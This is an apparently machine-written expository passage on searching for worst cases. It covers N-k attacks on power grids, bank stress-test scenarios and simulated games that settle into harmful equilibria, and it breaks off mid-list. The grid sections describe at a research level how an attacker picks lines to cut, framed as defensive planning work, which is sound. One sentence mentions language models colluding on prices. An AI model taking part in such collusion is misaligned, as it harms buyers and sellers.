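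The rule works well against chance failures because most double outages are harmless. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, checked every pair among the 2,896 lines and transformers of a public test grid. Of about 4.2 million pairs, only 540 caused a blackout of at least 5% of the load. But a storm can bring down several neighbouring lines at once, and an attacker would look for one of the 540 harmful pairs.

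Checking larger outages one by one soon becomes impossible. One public test grid has 5,997 lines, which makes about 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples:

5,997 × 5,996 × 5,995 / 6 ≈ 3.59 × 10¹⁰

At a tenth of a second each, checking the pairs would take three weeks and checking the triples 114 years. The results would also apply to only one pattern of demand and generation, which changes within the hour.

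### The attacker and the operator

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, framed the search as a two-move game. An attacker removes components to cause as much damage as possible. The operator then adjusts the output of the generators, and disconnects customers where necessary, to minimize the damage. Planners can also use the attacker to represent a storm and find the worst damage it could do.

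In the version that most later work uses, the attacker cuts k lines and the damage is the load shed. Let x_ij be 1 if the attacker cuts the line between buses i and j, and 0 otherwise. (A bus is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect.) The attacker's problem is

max over x of D(x), with Σ x_ij = k

where D(x) is the outcome of the operator's own problem,

D(x) = min Σ s_i

and s_i is the load shed at bus i. The operator has to respect these constraints:

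| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| At each bus, generation minus the demand still served equals the net flow out | g_i − (d_i − s_i) = Σ flows out − Σ flows in |
| The flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends | p_ij = b_ij (θ_i − θ_j)(1 − x_ij) |
| No line exceeds its limit, and a cut line carries nothing | \|p_ij\| ≤ t_ij (1 − x_ij) |
| No generator exceeds its maximum | 0 ≤ g_i ≤ g_i^max |
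| The operator can't shed more load than there is | 0 ≤ s_i ≤ d_i |

The voltage angle θ measures how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus, and b is a constant of the line. The second constraint means the operator can't choose a route for the power. Once they have set the generators and the load to shed, physics determines the flow on every line.

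Engineers call these equations the DC approximation, although the grid carries alternating current. The exact equations multiply voltages by sines and cosines of the angles. The approximation ignores voltage levels, losses and reactive power, which does no useful work but takes up line capacity. These simplifications make the operator's problem a linear program for any given attack, which computers can solve quickly even for thousands of buses. The attacker's problem remains hard because each line is either cut or left intact, and there are billions of combinations.

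In 2004, Salmeron and colleagues solved the game with a rule of thumb. Their program rated each component by the power flowing through it, removed the most valuable set that the attacker had the resources to hit, recomputed the flows and repeated. On a test grid with 2,850 MW of load, a plan that cut six lines shed 1,373 MW, more than a rival plan that hit a substation. The ranking changed when they counted the energy lost until repairs were complete, because they assumed that repairing a line took three days and replacing a transformer took 32. The worst plan they then found shed 557,712 MWh. When they treated the two substations in that plan as invulnerable, the worst plan they found shed 272,160 MWh. The rule of thumb could miss worse plans.

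### Bounds that close on each other

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, replaced the rule of thumb with cutting planes, which limit how much damage the untried attacks could do. Suppose the program has solved the operator's problem for one attack, x̂. It now knows the load shed and the flow p̂ on each surviving line. It assumes that losing another line costs at most the power on that line, and that restoring a line never increases the load shed. Every other attack x then satisfies

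D(x) ≤ D(x̂) + Σ |p̂_ij| x_ij

where the sum covers the lines that x̂ left in service. This inequality is called a cut. With line outages only, the search repeats four steps:

1. Solve the operator's problem for the current attack. The highest load shed so far is the lower bound on the worst case.
2. Add the cut for this attack.
3. Find the attack with the highest load shed that all the cuts together allow. That figure is the upper bound.
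4. Stop if the two bounds are within a tolerance, such as 1%. Otherwise, try the attack from step 3.

A small grid illustrates the bounds. One power station supplies four towns. Town A needs 100 MW and has two identical lines, A1 and A2, each with a limit of 80 MW. Towns B, C and D need 60, 30 and 20 MW and have one line each. (The grid breaks the N-1 rule, but it is small enough to work through by hand.) The attacker can cut two of the five lines, so there are ten possible pairs.

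Suppose the search starts with C and D. This sheds 50 MW and leaves 50 MW on A1, 50 MW on A2 and 60 MW on B, so the first cut is

D(x) ≤ 50 + 50 x_A1 + 50 x_A2 + 60 x_B

The highest value it allows is 160 MW, for A1 and B together. The search tries that pair and finds that it sheds only 80 MW, because A2 can still carry 80 of town A's 100 MW. The rest of the search goes like this:

| Lines cut | Load shed (MW) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
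|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 50 | 50 | 160 |
| A1 and B | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| A2 and B | 80 | 80 | 150 |
| A1 and A2 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| B and C | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The bounds meet after five pairs, so the search can skip the other five. The worst pair doesn't include B, even though B is the worst single line to lose. A planner who ranked the lines individually and picked the top two would have chosen B and C.

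On a public test grid with two areas, the method improved on some of the plans from 2004 and matched the answers of exact methods. No case took more than 170 seconds on a laptop.

### When the upper bound is a proof

The upper bound is proven only if the assumption behind the cuts holds. Salmeron and colleagues showed in the 2009 paper that it can fail, using an example of two buses joined by two lines with the same constant b but limits of 10 and 100 MW. With the smaller line out of service, the other can carry 100 MW. With both in service, the power splits equally between them, so the smaller line reaches its limit when the total is 20 MW. Restoring the smaller line therefore reduces the capacity by 80 MW. This is a form of Braess's paradox, best known from road traffic, in which an extra link makes a network worse.

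If the customers at the far end need 100 MW, a cut computed with the small line out of service sets an upper bound of zero on the load shed when both lines are in service. The true load shed is 80 MW. An operator could avoid shedding load by switching off the small line, but the standard model doesn't allow that.

Salmeron and colleagues ran thousands of iterations and never found an attack that exceeded its upper bound. This is limited evidence that the bounds are valid, because the search tries only the attacks with the highest bounds. If a faulty cut gives the worst attack too low a bound, the search may stop without trying it.

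*Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (Sundar, Mastin and colleagues, 2024) provides a better check by comparing the heuristic cuts with an exact method on a 73-bus test grid. The exact method replaces the operator's linear minimisation with its dual, a maximisation with the same optimal value. Both players then maximise, so a standard solver can treat the whole game as one problem and prove its answer optimal. Both methods searched for the attack with the highest average load shed across 200 scenarios in which a handful of components in one region had already failed, as in a storm.

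Both methods gave the same load shed for every k from 1 to 10. At k = 3 the load shed was 835 MW, and finding it took 248 seconds with the cuts and 960 with the exact method. At k = 6 the exact method was faster, taking 2,386 seconds against 6,179 with the cuts. The cuts seem trustworthy on this grid because the results match, but that doesn't prove them valid on others. Even the exact method needs limits on the size of the dual variables, and Sundar and colleagues assumed their limits were valid. Researchers can also compute cuts that are guaranteed to hold, but the gap between the bounds then tends to close slowly.

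### Faster searches with weaker guarantees

Screening ranks outages with a quick formula and simulates only the highest-ranked ones. A common formula uses line outage distribution factors, which give the share of a lost line's flow that shifts to each remaining line. If a line carrying 200 MW fails and its factor for a neighbouring line is 0.3, the neighbouring line gains 60 MW. Mai and colleagues object that screening still has to score a huge number of combinations and does not guarantee that the worst ones will be simulated.

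Rezaei and colleagues instead start with a large set of outages that causes a blackout and narrow it down. Their search, called Random Chemistry, removes 80 random lines and transformers at once, which usually causes a large blackout. It then tries random subsets of 40 until one also causes a large blackout, and repeats this with subsets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. Among the last five, it tests every pair, then every triple and so on, and keeps the first combination that causes a large blackout. A successful run took about 47 simulations on average. The search found all 540 pairs that cause a large blackout, along with 38,212 triples that cause one although no pair within them does.

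Unlike the two-level model, this search was designed to estimate the total risk, which is the probability of each outage times the load it sheds, added up over all outages. Rezaei and colleagues estimated it more than 100 times faster than plain random sampling could. They found that halving the failure rates of just three lines would reduce the risk by a third. The dangerous triples accounted for only 0.8% of the risk, because the researchers assumed that lines fail independently, which makes any particular three very unlikely to fail together. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't cover the risk of someone cutting three lines on purpose.

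Mai and colleagues train a diffusion model to propose severe outages for the grid's current state. For example, if each independent proposal has at least a 10% chance of being severe, 44 proposals reduce the chance that none is severe to below 1%. The guarantee covers finding at least one severe outage, but not the worst one. It depends on the chance that a single proposal is severe, which the researchers estimate in advance from other operating states. On a 39-bus grid with six lines out, the method took about half a second, while checking every combination took more than three hours. Almost all of the time saved comes from checking only 200 of about 9.4 million combinations.

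Neural approximations let researchers use the full alternating-current equations, which are too slow to solve for every attack. Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, train a neural network to predict how much load is shed, given which lines are out and the demand at each bus. The network replaces the operator's problem, and its simple structure lets a solver search for the attack with the highest predicted load shed. Because the prediction for that attack may be badly wrong, the researchers also require a physically possible state of the grid that sheds about as much load as predicted. They then recompute the load shed for up to ten of the best candidates with the full equations.

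On a 118-bus grid, the attacks found this way shed 3.7% less load on average than the worst attack, and 18.6% less in the least successful case. For outages of up to five lines, larger than most in the training data, the average shortfall was 6.5%. A search took about 15 seconds, while solving all 3,003 five-line combinations would take about 20 hours. However, the attacker could choose from only 15 lines, which the researchers picked because they appeared in the most damaging three-line attacks. When they expanded the set to 31 lines, many of them rare in the training data, the average shortfall rose to 11.2% and the largest to 37.4%. They also excluded every attack that splits the grid into separate parts.

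### Lines that trip by themselves

In the standard two-level model, the operator responds before anything else can fail. In a real grid, automatic protection disconnects overloaded lines, sometimes within seconds, and these disconnections can cascade. Salmeron and colleagues left cascades out of both their models. In 2009 they argued that operators can undo a cascade within hours or days, while destroyed transformers may take weeks or months to replace. That argument is reasonable when damage is measured as energy lost over a month, but not when it is measured as the number of people who lose power in the first hour.

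Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, add the automatic trips. After the attacker cuts k lines, their program lets the generators in each connected part of the grid adjust to restore the balance. It then recomputes the flows without shedding any load, and every line above its limit trips. The operator acts only after these trips, with both the cut and tripped lines out of service.

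In the four-town grid, this changes the worst pair. If the attacker cuts A1, all 100 MW for town A shifts to A2, which has a limit of 80 MW and trips. The town then loses 100 MW instead of 20. The worst pair is now A1 and B (or A2 and B), which sheds 160 MW. Under the standard model, that pair shed 80 MW and the worst pair was A1 and A2.

Chio and colleagues compared the two models on 18 public test grids, the largest with 5,997 lines, for k from 1 to 8. This is how much more load the worst attack shed, on average, with automatic trips:

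| Grid loading | k = 1 | k = 8 | All k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 161.5% | 24.6% | 60.8% |
| Heavy | 423.3% | 54.6% | 135.6% |

On a 240-bus test grid with k = 3, the load shed rose from 20,933 MW to 36,228 MW, or from 14.5% to 25.1% of total demand. The two attacks shared two of their three lines. Part of the increase comes from the different third line, and part from trips that the standard model omits even for the three lines in its own solution.

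Across all the grids under typical load, the new model's targets included only 49.6% of the standard model's. In 22% of cases, the two models had no targets in common. These differences matter to a utility deciding which lines to reinforce, but some may be harmless because a grid can have several attacks that are almost equally bad.

The percentages probably overstate the effect on a real grid. Chio and colleagues start each test grid from the cheapest way to meet demand, without requiring that the grid survive an outage. A grid that meets the N-1 standard would survive any single outage, and the two models differ most at k = 1. Their program also trips every line that exceeds its limit, however slightly. The simulator that Rezaei and colleagues used allows overloads of up to 10% and trips lines above that after a delay, which is shorter for larger overloads. On the other hand, Chio and colleagues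 compute only one round of trips, so they miss any lines that those trips overload.

Including the trips adds little computing time. At k = 8 under typical load, the standard model took an average of 93 milliseconds per bus and the new model took 123. A version that put the trips inside the operator's equations took 930 milliseconds per bus and failed to solve any grid with more than 300 buses within half an hour. The new model is fast because it computes the trips in a separate program and passes the result to the operator's problem.

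Chio and colleagues prove that this separation produces the same cuts as the combined version. However, they use the heuristic cuts, and automatic trips make the assumption behind those cuts less plausible. In the four-town grid, A1 carries 50 MW, but losing it now sheds 100 MW of load. A cut computed from the loss of B and C gives an upper bound of 140 MW for the load shed when A1 and B are lost, but the true figure is 160 MW. The load shed Chio and colleagues report is therefore the worst their search found, and the true maximum in their model could be higher.

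### A more detailed response

The worst case depends on how the model represents the grid's response, and each added detail seems to change it. A separate program computes the trips, so Chio and colleagues could replace it with a full dynamic simulator, which models how the generators and their controls behave in the moments after an outage. With the simulator, the worst attack on a modified version of the 240-bus grid caused about 13% more load shedding than with the simple trip rule, for both k = 1 and k = 2. For k = 2 the search took 6,559 seconds instead of 245. The simulator can't handle a grid that has split into parts, so the search had to exclude every attack that causes a split, and this kept the researchers from exploring larger values of k properly.

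Each attack in these tests leads to one fixed sequence of failures. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) instead treats the later failures as random. On a 39-bus grid, the risk depended strongly on the cascade's path as well as on the first outage. A search that follows only one path per attack could therefore rank an attack as mild because its most likely path is mild.

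The choice of power-flow equations also affects which outages a search finds. *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases* (Tönges, Braun and Härtel, 2025) compares the DC approximation with a linearised version of the alternating-current (AC) equations, which keeps voltage levels and reactive power. The comparison used a public test grid with 82 buses and 16 combinations of demand and generation. For each combination, the study listed the five worst two-line outages under the linearised AC model and at least 50 under the DC model. The DC lists lacked 15.6% of the outages on the AC lists. The DC model missed more of them on the summer day than on the winter day, especially in the morning and evening, when there was less renewable generation.

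Cho and colleagues recheck a fast model's candidates with a detailed model, which solves only part of this problem. In the comparison by Tönges and colleagues, even 50 candidates did not always include all of the five worst cases.

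## Worst-case scenarios for banks

Anyone searching for a bank's worst case has to define which scenarios are plausible enough to count, and the result depends heavily on that definition. A financial crisis has no obvious limit on its severity, unlike an attack on a power grid, where the attacker can cut at most k lines. House prices could fall by 10% or by 90%, and an unrestricted search would return the largest fall.

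### The usual stress test

A bank's losses depend on risk factors such as economic growth, interest rates, exchange rates and house prices. In a stress test, the bank or its supervisor assumes bad values for these factors and calculates how much capital the bank would lose. The main result is usually the CET1 ratio, which is the bank's core capital as a share of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

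Large regulatory tests typically use a single adverse scenario. *Enhancing Financial Stability* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) describes how European Union officials write theirs. They agree on the main risks, turn them into a story, translate the story into economic shocks, and use a model to compute three years of GDP, unemployment and prices. Every bank then calculates its losses under the same scenario. While writing the scenario, officials often soften it to make it comparable across countries. Nobody systematically assesses how severe it is, and its likelihood is generally unknown.

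### Searching a region of plausible moves

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, proposed a search instead. The tester fixes a region of plausible factor values, and a program finds the largest expected loss inside it. They measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance,

Maha(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

where r lists the factor values in the scenario, μ lists their expected values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. With one factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. With several, it also depends on whether the moves fit the usual correlations.

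If two factors, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of 0.5, move by a and b, the distance is √((a² − ab + b²)/0.75). The distance is 3.46 when both rise by 3, but 6 when one rises by 3 and the other falls by 3, because positively correlated factors rarely move so far apart.

The region contains every scenario with a distance of at most k. For a linear portfolio, the loss is wᵀd, where d = r − μ is the vector of moves and w gives the loss per unit of each move. At the worst point, the edge of the region runs parallel to the lines of equal loss, which means that Σ⁻¹d is proportional to w. The worst moves are therefore a multiple of Σw, and scaling them to a distance of k gives

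d = k Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

largest loss = k √(wᵀΣw)

Suppose the loss weights are 3 and 4. Then Σw = (3 + 0.5 × 4, 0.5 × 3 + 4) = (5, 5.5), and wᵀΣw = 3 × 5 + 4 × 5.5 = 37. At k = 3, the largest loss is 3√37 = 18.25. A tester who moves one factor at a time finds less:

| Scenario | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 at 3, factor 2 unchanged | 3 | 0 | 3.46 | 9 |
| Factor 1 at 3, factor 2 at its expected value | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
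| Factor 2 at 3, factor 1 at its expected value | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Worst case | 2.47 | 2.71 | 3 | 18.25 |

"Expected value" here means the value expected given the other factor's move. Breuer and colleagues show that if the distribution is elliptical, such as the normal distribution, a scenario is most plausible when the factors it leaves open are set to these values. Leaving factor 2 unchanged makes the scenario less plausible and milder.

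### Loans in Swiss francs

The gap is much larger for portfolios that aren't linear. Breuer and colleagues modelled 100 one-year loans worth €10,000 each, either in euros or in Swiss francs, to borrowers whose income is in euros. The risk factors were GDP, the exchange rate and the interest rates in both currencies. The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in GDP, which has a distance of 5.42, and the search looked for the worst scenario at the same distance. The table shows the bank's expected profit in euros:

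| Loans | Normal conditions | GDP falls by 3% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

In the worst case, the franc loans to the weaker borrowers lose more than the 8% capital that regulators required the bank to hold against those loans. When the franc rises, these borrowers owe more in euros, and many default. The GDP scenario, however, makes franc loans to these borrowers look safer than euro loans.

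The size of the region can even change the direction of the worst move. For the weaker franc borrowers, the worst case at distance 2 is a fall in the franc, which slightly reduces the value of the bank's interest margin. At distance 4 it is a rise in the franc, and the bank loses €26,084. A risk manager who chose the smaller region would prepare for a fall in the franc and miss the larger loss from a rise.

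### How many factors to include

Earlier researchers defined the plausible region by the probability it contains, such as 95%. The worst loss then depends on how finely the model divides the risks. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers who test the same bond portfolio. One represents each interest-rate curve by 7 maturities and has 150 factors, while the other uses 15 maturities and has 310. With a 95% region, the second manager's worst loss is 1.4 times the first's.

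This dependence on the number of factors arises because a random draw deviates a little in every factor, and the deviations add up. Under a normal distribution, about 1% of draws lie beyond distance 3 with two factors, but about 98% do with twenty. To contain 95% of draws, the region must reach distance 13.4 with 150 factors and 18.8 with 310, which is 1.4 times as far.

Breuer and colleagues remedy this by fixing the distance k instead of the probability. A factor that doesn't affect the portfolio has a weight of zero, so adding it leaves the largest loss unchanged. Even when the search region contains only 2% of draws, most of the draws outside it do little harm to a linear portfolio. In the two-factor example, the loss has a standard deviation of √37, so under a normal distribution it has a 0.13% probability of exceeding 18.25, however many irrelevant factors the model includes.

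The remedy works less well when many factors matter and the portfolio isn't linear. Suppose a bank has sold options on twenty independent currencies, and its loss is the sum of the squared currency moves, with each move measured in standard deviations. The largest loss within distance k = 3 is 9, which is less than the average loss of 20, so for this portfolio k has to grow with the number of factors.

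### Searching over probability distributions

A crisis can also change the distribution itself, for instance when assets that normally move separately all fall together. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, therefore search over whole distributions instead of single sets of factor values. They measure how far an alternative distribution Q lies from the estimated distribution P₀ by relative entropy,

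D(Q‖P₀) = E_Q[ log( Q(r) / P₀(r) ) ]

This is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of how much more likely Q makes each outcome than P₀ does. The program looks for the Q with the highest expected loss among all those with a relative entropy of at most k. Except in some special cases, the answer has the form

Q(r) ∝ P₀(r) exp(θ L(r))

where L(r) is the loss in scenario r. The worst distribution makes every scenario more likely in proportion to the exponential of its loss, and θ is as large as the limit allows. For a single loan with a 2% chance of default, a limit of 0.016 lets that chance rise to 5%, and a limit of 0.084 lets it rise to 10%.

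In the linear two-factor example with normal factors, both methods give the same result. The worst distribution has the same shape as the estimated one but is centred at (2.47, 2.71), which gives an expected loss of 18.25. A relative-entropy limit of 4.5 corresponds to a distance of 3, because shifting a normal distribution by a distance m gives a relative entropy of m²/2. The results differ for loans and options, because the worst distribution can also be wider than the estimated one or have stronger correlations.

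The tester has to choose the limit by hand. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (2013) also discusses the objection that an outcome with zero probability under P₀ has zero probability under every alternative. Breuer and Csiszár don't consider this a serious obstacle in practice, because testers can add similar distributions with almost the same expected losses. This solution works for technical cases, such as approximating a continuous distribution by a discrete one. But if the estimated model rules out negative interest rates, the search will never include them, however high the limit.

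### Too few crises to learn from

Both measures of plausibility start from a distribution estimated from history, which contains few crises. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) shows how badly a reasonable-looking estimate can fail. Deo simulated a reinsurance market with 30 firms and 10 sources of loss that tended to be extreme at the same time. A standard model, the Gaussian copula, had the correct distribution for each source but linked them as a normal distribution would. In 100,000 scenarios drawn from the Gaussian copula, no loss exceeded the level that the true model exceeds once in 1,000 draws. The true model would have produced about 100 such losses.

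Deo's alternative stretches past observations instead of fitting a model to them. It multiplies each factor z_j by s raised to the power

log(1 + z_j) / log(1 + z_max)

where s is greater than 1 and z_max is the largest factor in that observation. With s = 2, an observation of (9, 1) becomes about (18, 1.23). The dominant factor grows most, so the stretched scenario keeps the same main cause. The program then keeps the stretched scenarios whose losses exceed the threshold.

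The method came close to the true distribution of severe losses and the share of firms in distress, using at most 1,000 observations. But the data were simulated, and the mathematical guarantee applies only as losses become extremely large. The method also assumes that a future crisis will combine the factors in ways already seen in the data, so it wouldn't help with a new kind of crisis.

### Many scenarios for euro-area banks

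Aikman, Angotti and Budnik's full study, *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (2024), replaces the single official scenario with a large random sample. They used a European Central Bank (ECB) model that covers 19 euro-area economies and about 90 banks, which together make up around 70% of the sector. For each scenario, a program drew economic shocks from the historical record. It also varied the model's coefficients, because their estimates are uncertain. The simulations started at the end of 2022, when the banks' combined CET1 ratio was 15.2%, and ran for five years:

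| Horizon | Median CET1 ratio | Worst 10% fall below | Worst 1% fall below | Chance of a ratio below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.2% | 12.7% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 years | 14.2% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 5 years | 13.8% | 11.5% | −3.2% | 9% |

The medians barely differ, but the worst 1% gets much worse, partly because the model assumes that banks can't raise new capital.

To find the worst cases, the researchers sorted the scenarios by outcome and examined the worst 10%. This avoids having to search a complicated model, but like any plain random sampling, it produces few examples of very rare outcomes.

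The worst scenarios also depend on the time horizon. Over one year, the main danger was a surge in inflation that led to higher interest rates and lower share and bond prices. Over three years, it was an ordinary recession with low inflation. A test built around a three-year recession would miss the main short-term danger. Bank capital hardly responded to a moderate slowdown, but beyond a certain point a slightly worse economy caused much larger losses.

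Aikman and colleagues also compared their results with the EU's 2023 stress test. The official scenario was severe enough for most large banks, judged by their own worst 10% of outcomes, but for only some small banks. Some small banks have unusual portfolios, so a scenario that is bad for the whole system may not be bad for them.

A reverse stress test starts from a given loss and looks for scenarios that would cause it. In 2026 the ECB asked banks to find geopolitical scenarios that would reduce their CET1 ratios by 3 percentage points. According to Newsquawk's *ECB 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*, the exercise revealed some weaknesses in the banks' stress-testing frameworks.

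### Measuring how severe a scenario is

Officials can keep the single scenario and still measure how extreme it is. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, November 2025), an article for the ECB, estimates how far a model's shocks have to shift to turn the baseline forecast into the adverse scenario. The measure is closely related to relative entropy and is scaled to run from 0.5 to 1. A score of 0.5, comparable to a fair coin, means that no shift is needed, while a score near 1, comparable to a very biased coin, means that a large shift is needed.

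The EU scenario scored 0.81 in 2020, about 0.93 in 2023 and about 0.90 in 2025. But when the researchers account for the state of the economy, the 2025 scenario is the most severe of the three. Heavy debt amplifies shocks, and by their indicator this risk was lower at the start of 2025 than in 2021 or 2023, so it took larger shocks to produce a deep recession.

The score treats severity and implausibility as the same thing, and it can hide whether a scenario requires one extreme shock or many moderate ones. With eight variables over twelve quarters, a single shock of ten standard deviations scores 0.90, as do 96 shocks of about one standard deviation each, because the total distance is the same. The score also measures harm to the economy, not to banks. Figueres and colleagues deliberately separate the two because some shocks that hurt the economy, such as higher interest rates, can increase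 banks' income. Supervisors therefore still have to calculate banks' losses to find out whether they would survive.

### When banks react

The EU test requires banks to assume that their balance sheets neither grow nor shrink, which excludes ways that banks make a crisis worse. In the ECB model, a bank that is short of capital cuts its lending, which weakens the economy and causes further losses at all banks. Weaker banks also pay more to borrow, which reduces their profits. Aikman and colleagues found much larger capital losses with their model than in the 2023 EU test, but the scenarios also differed, so the difference isn't due to these reactions alone.

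Banks can also harm each other through fire sales, in which they sell assets quickly and push prices down. Summer and Breuer (2019), in *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, add this effect to a search over distributions. In their model, a bank whose losses leave it with too little capital for its size sells bonds and other marketable assets until it meets the limit again. If banks sell an amount q of an asset with price S, the new price is

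S′ = S (1 − q/D)

where D is the market's depth, which is larger for assets that trade in high volumes and have stable prices.

Suppose banks A and B each have assets of €100 billion, including €40 billion of the same bonds. A has €5 billion of capital, B has €6 billion, and neither may hold assets worth more than 20 times its capital. If A loses €1 billion on its loans, its capital falls to €4 billion and it can hold only €80 billion of assets, so it has to sell €19 billion of bonds. With a market depth of €400 billion, the sale lowers the bond price by 4.75%. B loses €1.9 billion, almost twice A's original loss, although it held none of the bad loans. B's assets are now about 24 times its capital, so it has to sell as well. A test with fixed balance sheets would show a loss of €1 billion at A and none at B.

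Summer and Breuer applied the model to 51 large European banks, with house prices in Italy and Spain as the only risk factors. They first found the worst distribution for direct losses on mortgages, then calculated the fire sales that followed. Searching in this order can miss the worst case, much as a grid search that leaves out automatic trips can pick the wrong lines. In the example, a loss of €1.5 billion at a third bank with plenty of capital would at first be worse than A's loss, but it would trigger no sales.

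The model also assumes that banks sell only when they break the limit. A real bank that expected others to sell might sell first to get a better price, and prices could then fall before any bank was short of capital.

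## Finding harmful equilibria with simulated games

Banks can start selling only because they expect other banks to sell. This failure needs no outside disturbance, so a search over disturbances can easily miss it. The tester instead has to find which combinations of behaviour are self-sustaining and how much harm each one does.

Suppose two traders own the same bond, and each can hold it or sell it. A trader's payoff depends on both choices:

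| | The other holds | The other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Sell | 3 | 1 |

If both hold, each gets 4, and a trader who switched to selling would get 3. If both sell, each gets 1, and a trader who switched to holding would get 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the traders earn 8 in total when both hold and only 2 when both sell. The bad outcome can occur without either trader being malicious or mistaken, because selling is the best response to selling.

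The same payoffs can describe a large market. If a fraction h of the other traders hold, holding pays 4h on average and selling pays 3h + (1 − h) = 1 + 2h. Selling therefore pays more when fewer than half of the others hold. A market will drift towards everyone holding if 60% hold at the start, and towards everyone selling if only 40% do.

### From simulations to a payoff table

In a realistic market, nobody can write down the payoffs in advance. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates them from simulations. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work on the method. A tester looking for harm would use it like this:

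1. Choose some candidate strategies, such as a few trading rules.
2. Simulate combinations of them, with many runs for each combination.
3. Enter each strategy's average payoff in a table.
4. Solve the table for equilibria.
5. Measure the harm at each equilibrium, for example by how far the total payoff falls short of the best possible.

A simulation can produce almost any outcome if its agents behave strangely enough. Solving for equilibria filters out the outcomes that some agent would want to leave. The filter depends on regret, which is the most that any player could gain by switching strategy alone:

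regret(σ) = max over i and s′ of [ uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

Here σ lists everyone's strategies, σ₋ᵢ lists those of everyone except player i, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. An equilibrium has a regret of zero. If one trader holds and the other sells, the holder could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by selling, and the seller could raise theirs from 3 to 4 by holding, so the regret is 1.

The players' payoffs alone may not measure the harm. Wellman and colleagues simulate an auction in which three bidders can each offer 30%, 50% or 70% of what an item is worth to them. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is for all three to offer 30%. Each then earns 51.5 on average, compared with 22.0 if all offer 70%. The bidders gain at the seller's expense. Price collusion, including by language models, likewise looks like a success if we count only the colluders' profits.

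The method has also helped explain real problems among automated agents. In a 2003 tournament, trading programs that bought parts and sold computers went through periods of ruinous price cutting, and an analysis of the game gave some insight into why. A later study found that higher storage costs made the programs buy fewer parts, but no cost in the reasonable range stopped them from buying too many.

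### Too many combinations

With n interchangeable players and m strategies, only the number of players using each strategy matters. That still leaves (n + m − 1)! / (n! (m − 1)!) combinations. For 100 players and 5 strategies, this is

104 × 103 × 102 × 101 / 24 ≈ 4.6 million

At 20,000 one-second runs for each combination, filling the table would take about 2,900 years on one computer.

Player reduction replaces the game with a smaller one. The usual version, deviation-preserving reduction, treats one player as an individual and groups the rest into equal blocks. To reduce 100 traders to four players, the tester keeps one trader as an individual and divides the other 99 into three blocks of 33. The payoff for holding against "hold, sell, sell" is what one holder earns in the full market when 33 of the others hold and 66 sell. The reduced game requires only 175 combinations.

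An older version of the reduction makes whole blocks of players switch strategies together, which can hide a harmful equilibrium. Suppose 100 traders are all selling, and the reduction splits them into two blocks of 50. If one block switches to holding, each member earns 4 × 49/99, or 1.98, because 49 of the 99 other traders also hold. Selling pays only 1, so the reduced game has no equilibrium in which everyone sells. In the full market, a trader who switched alone would earn nothing, so everyone selling is an equilibrium.

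Deviation-preserving reduction keeps every equilibrium in which all players use the same single strategy, but it only approximates equilibria in which players mix strategies. Wellman and colleagues say the error can be arbitrarily large, though it was small in simulated financial markets with up to 216 traders. The method also requires players to be interchangeable, at least within groups such as "large banks" and "small banks".

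### Noisy payoffs

Each entry in the table is an average over random runs, so sampling error can create false equilibria or hide real ones. Suppose the table shows payoffs of 0.4 for selling and 0.6 for holding when the other trader sells, but the true payoffs are 1 and 0. Holding then looks better than selling, so the harmful equilibrium disappears from the table.

The tester can fix this by keeping near-equilibria as well. If every entry in the table is within ε of its true value, every true equilibrium has a regret of at most 2ε in the table. In the example, the largest error is 0.6, so the tester should keep every outcome with a regret of up to 1.2. "Both sell" has a regret of 0.2 in the table, so it stays on the list. The list will also contain some false alarms, with true regrets of up to 4ε.

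Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs per combination:

runs = c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

where c is the range of payoffs in single runs, K is the number of entries and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With c = 10, four entries and δ = 0.05, getting every error below 0.1 takes about 25,000 runs per combination. The formula is cautious. In a small auction with only 20 runs per combination, a similar bound allowed errors of up to 5.6, but the equilibrium computed from the table had a true regret of just 0.01.

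### Training new strategies

A table can contain only the strategies that somebody put in it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, adds new ones automatically:

1. Start with one or more strategies and fill in the table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of strategies for the opponents.
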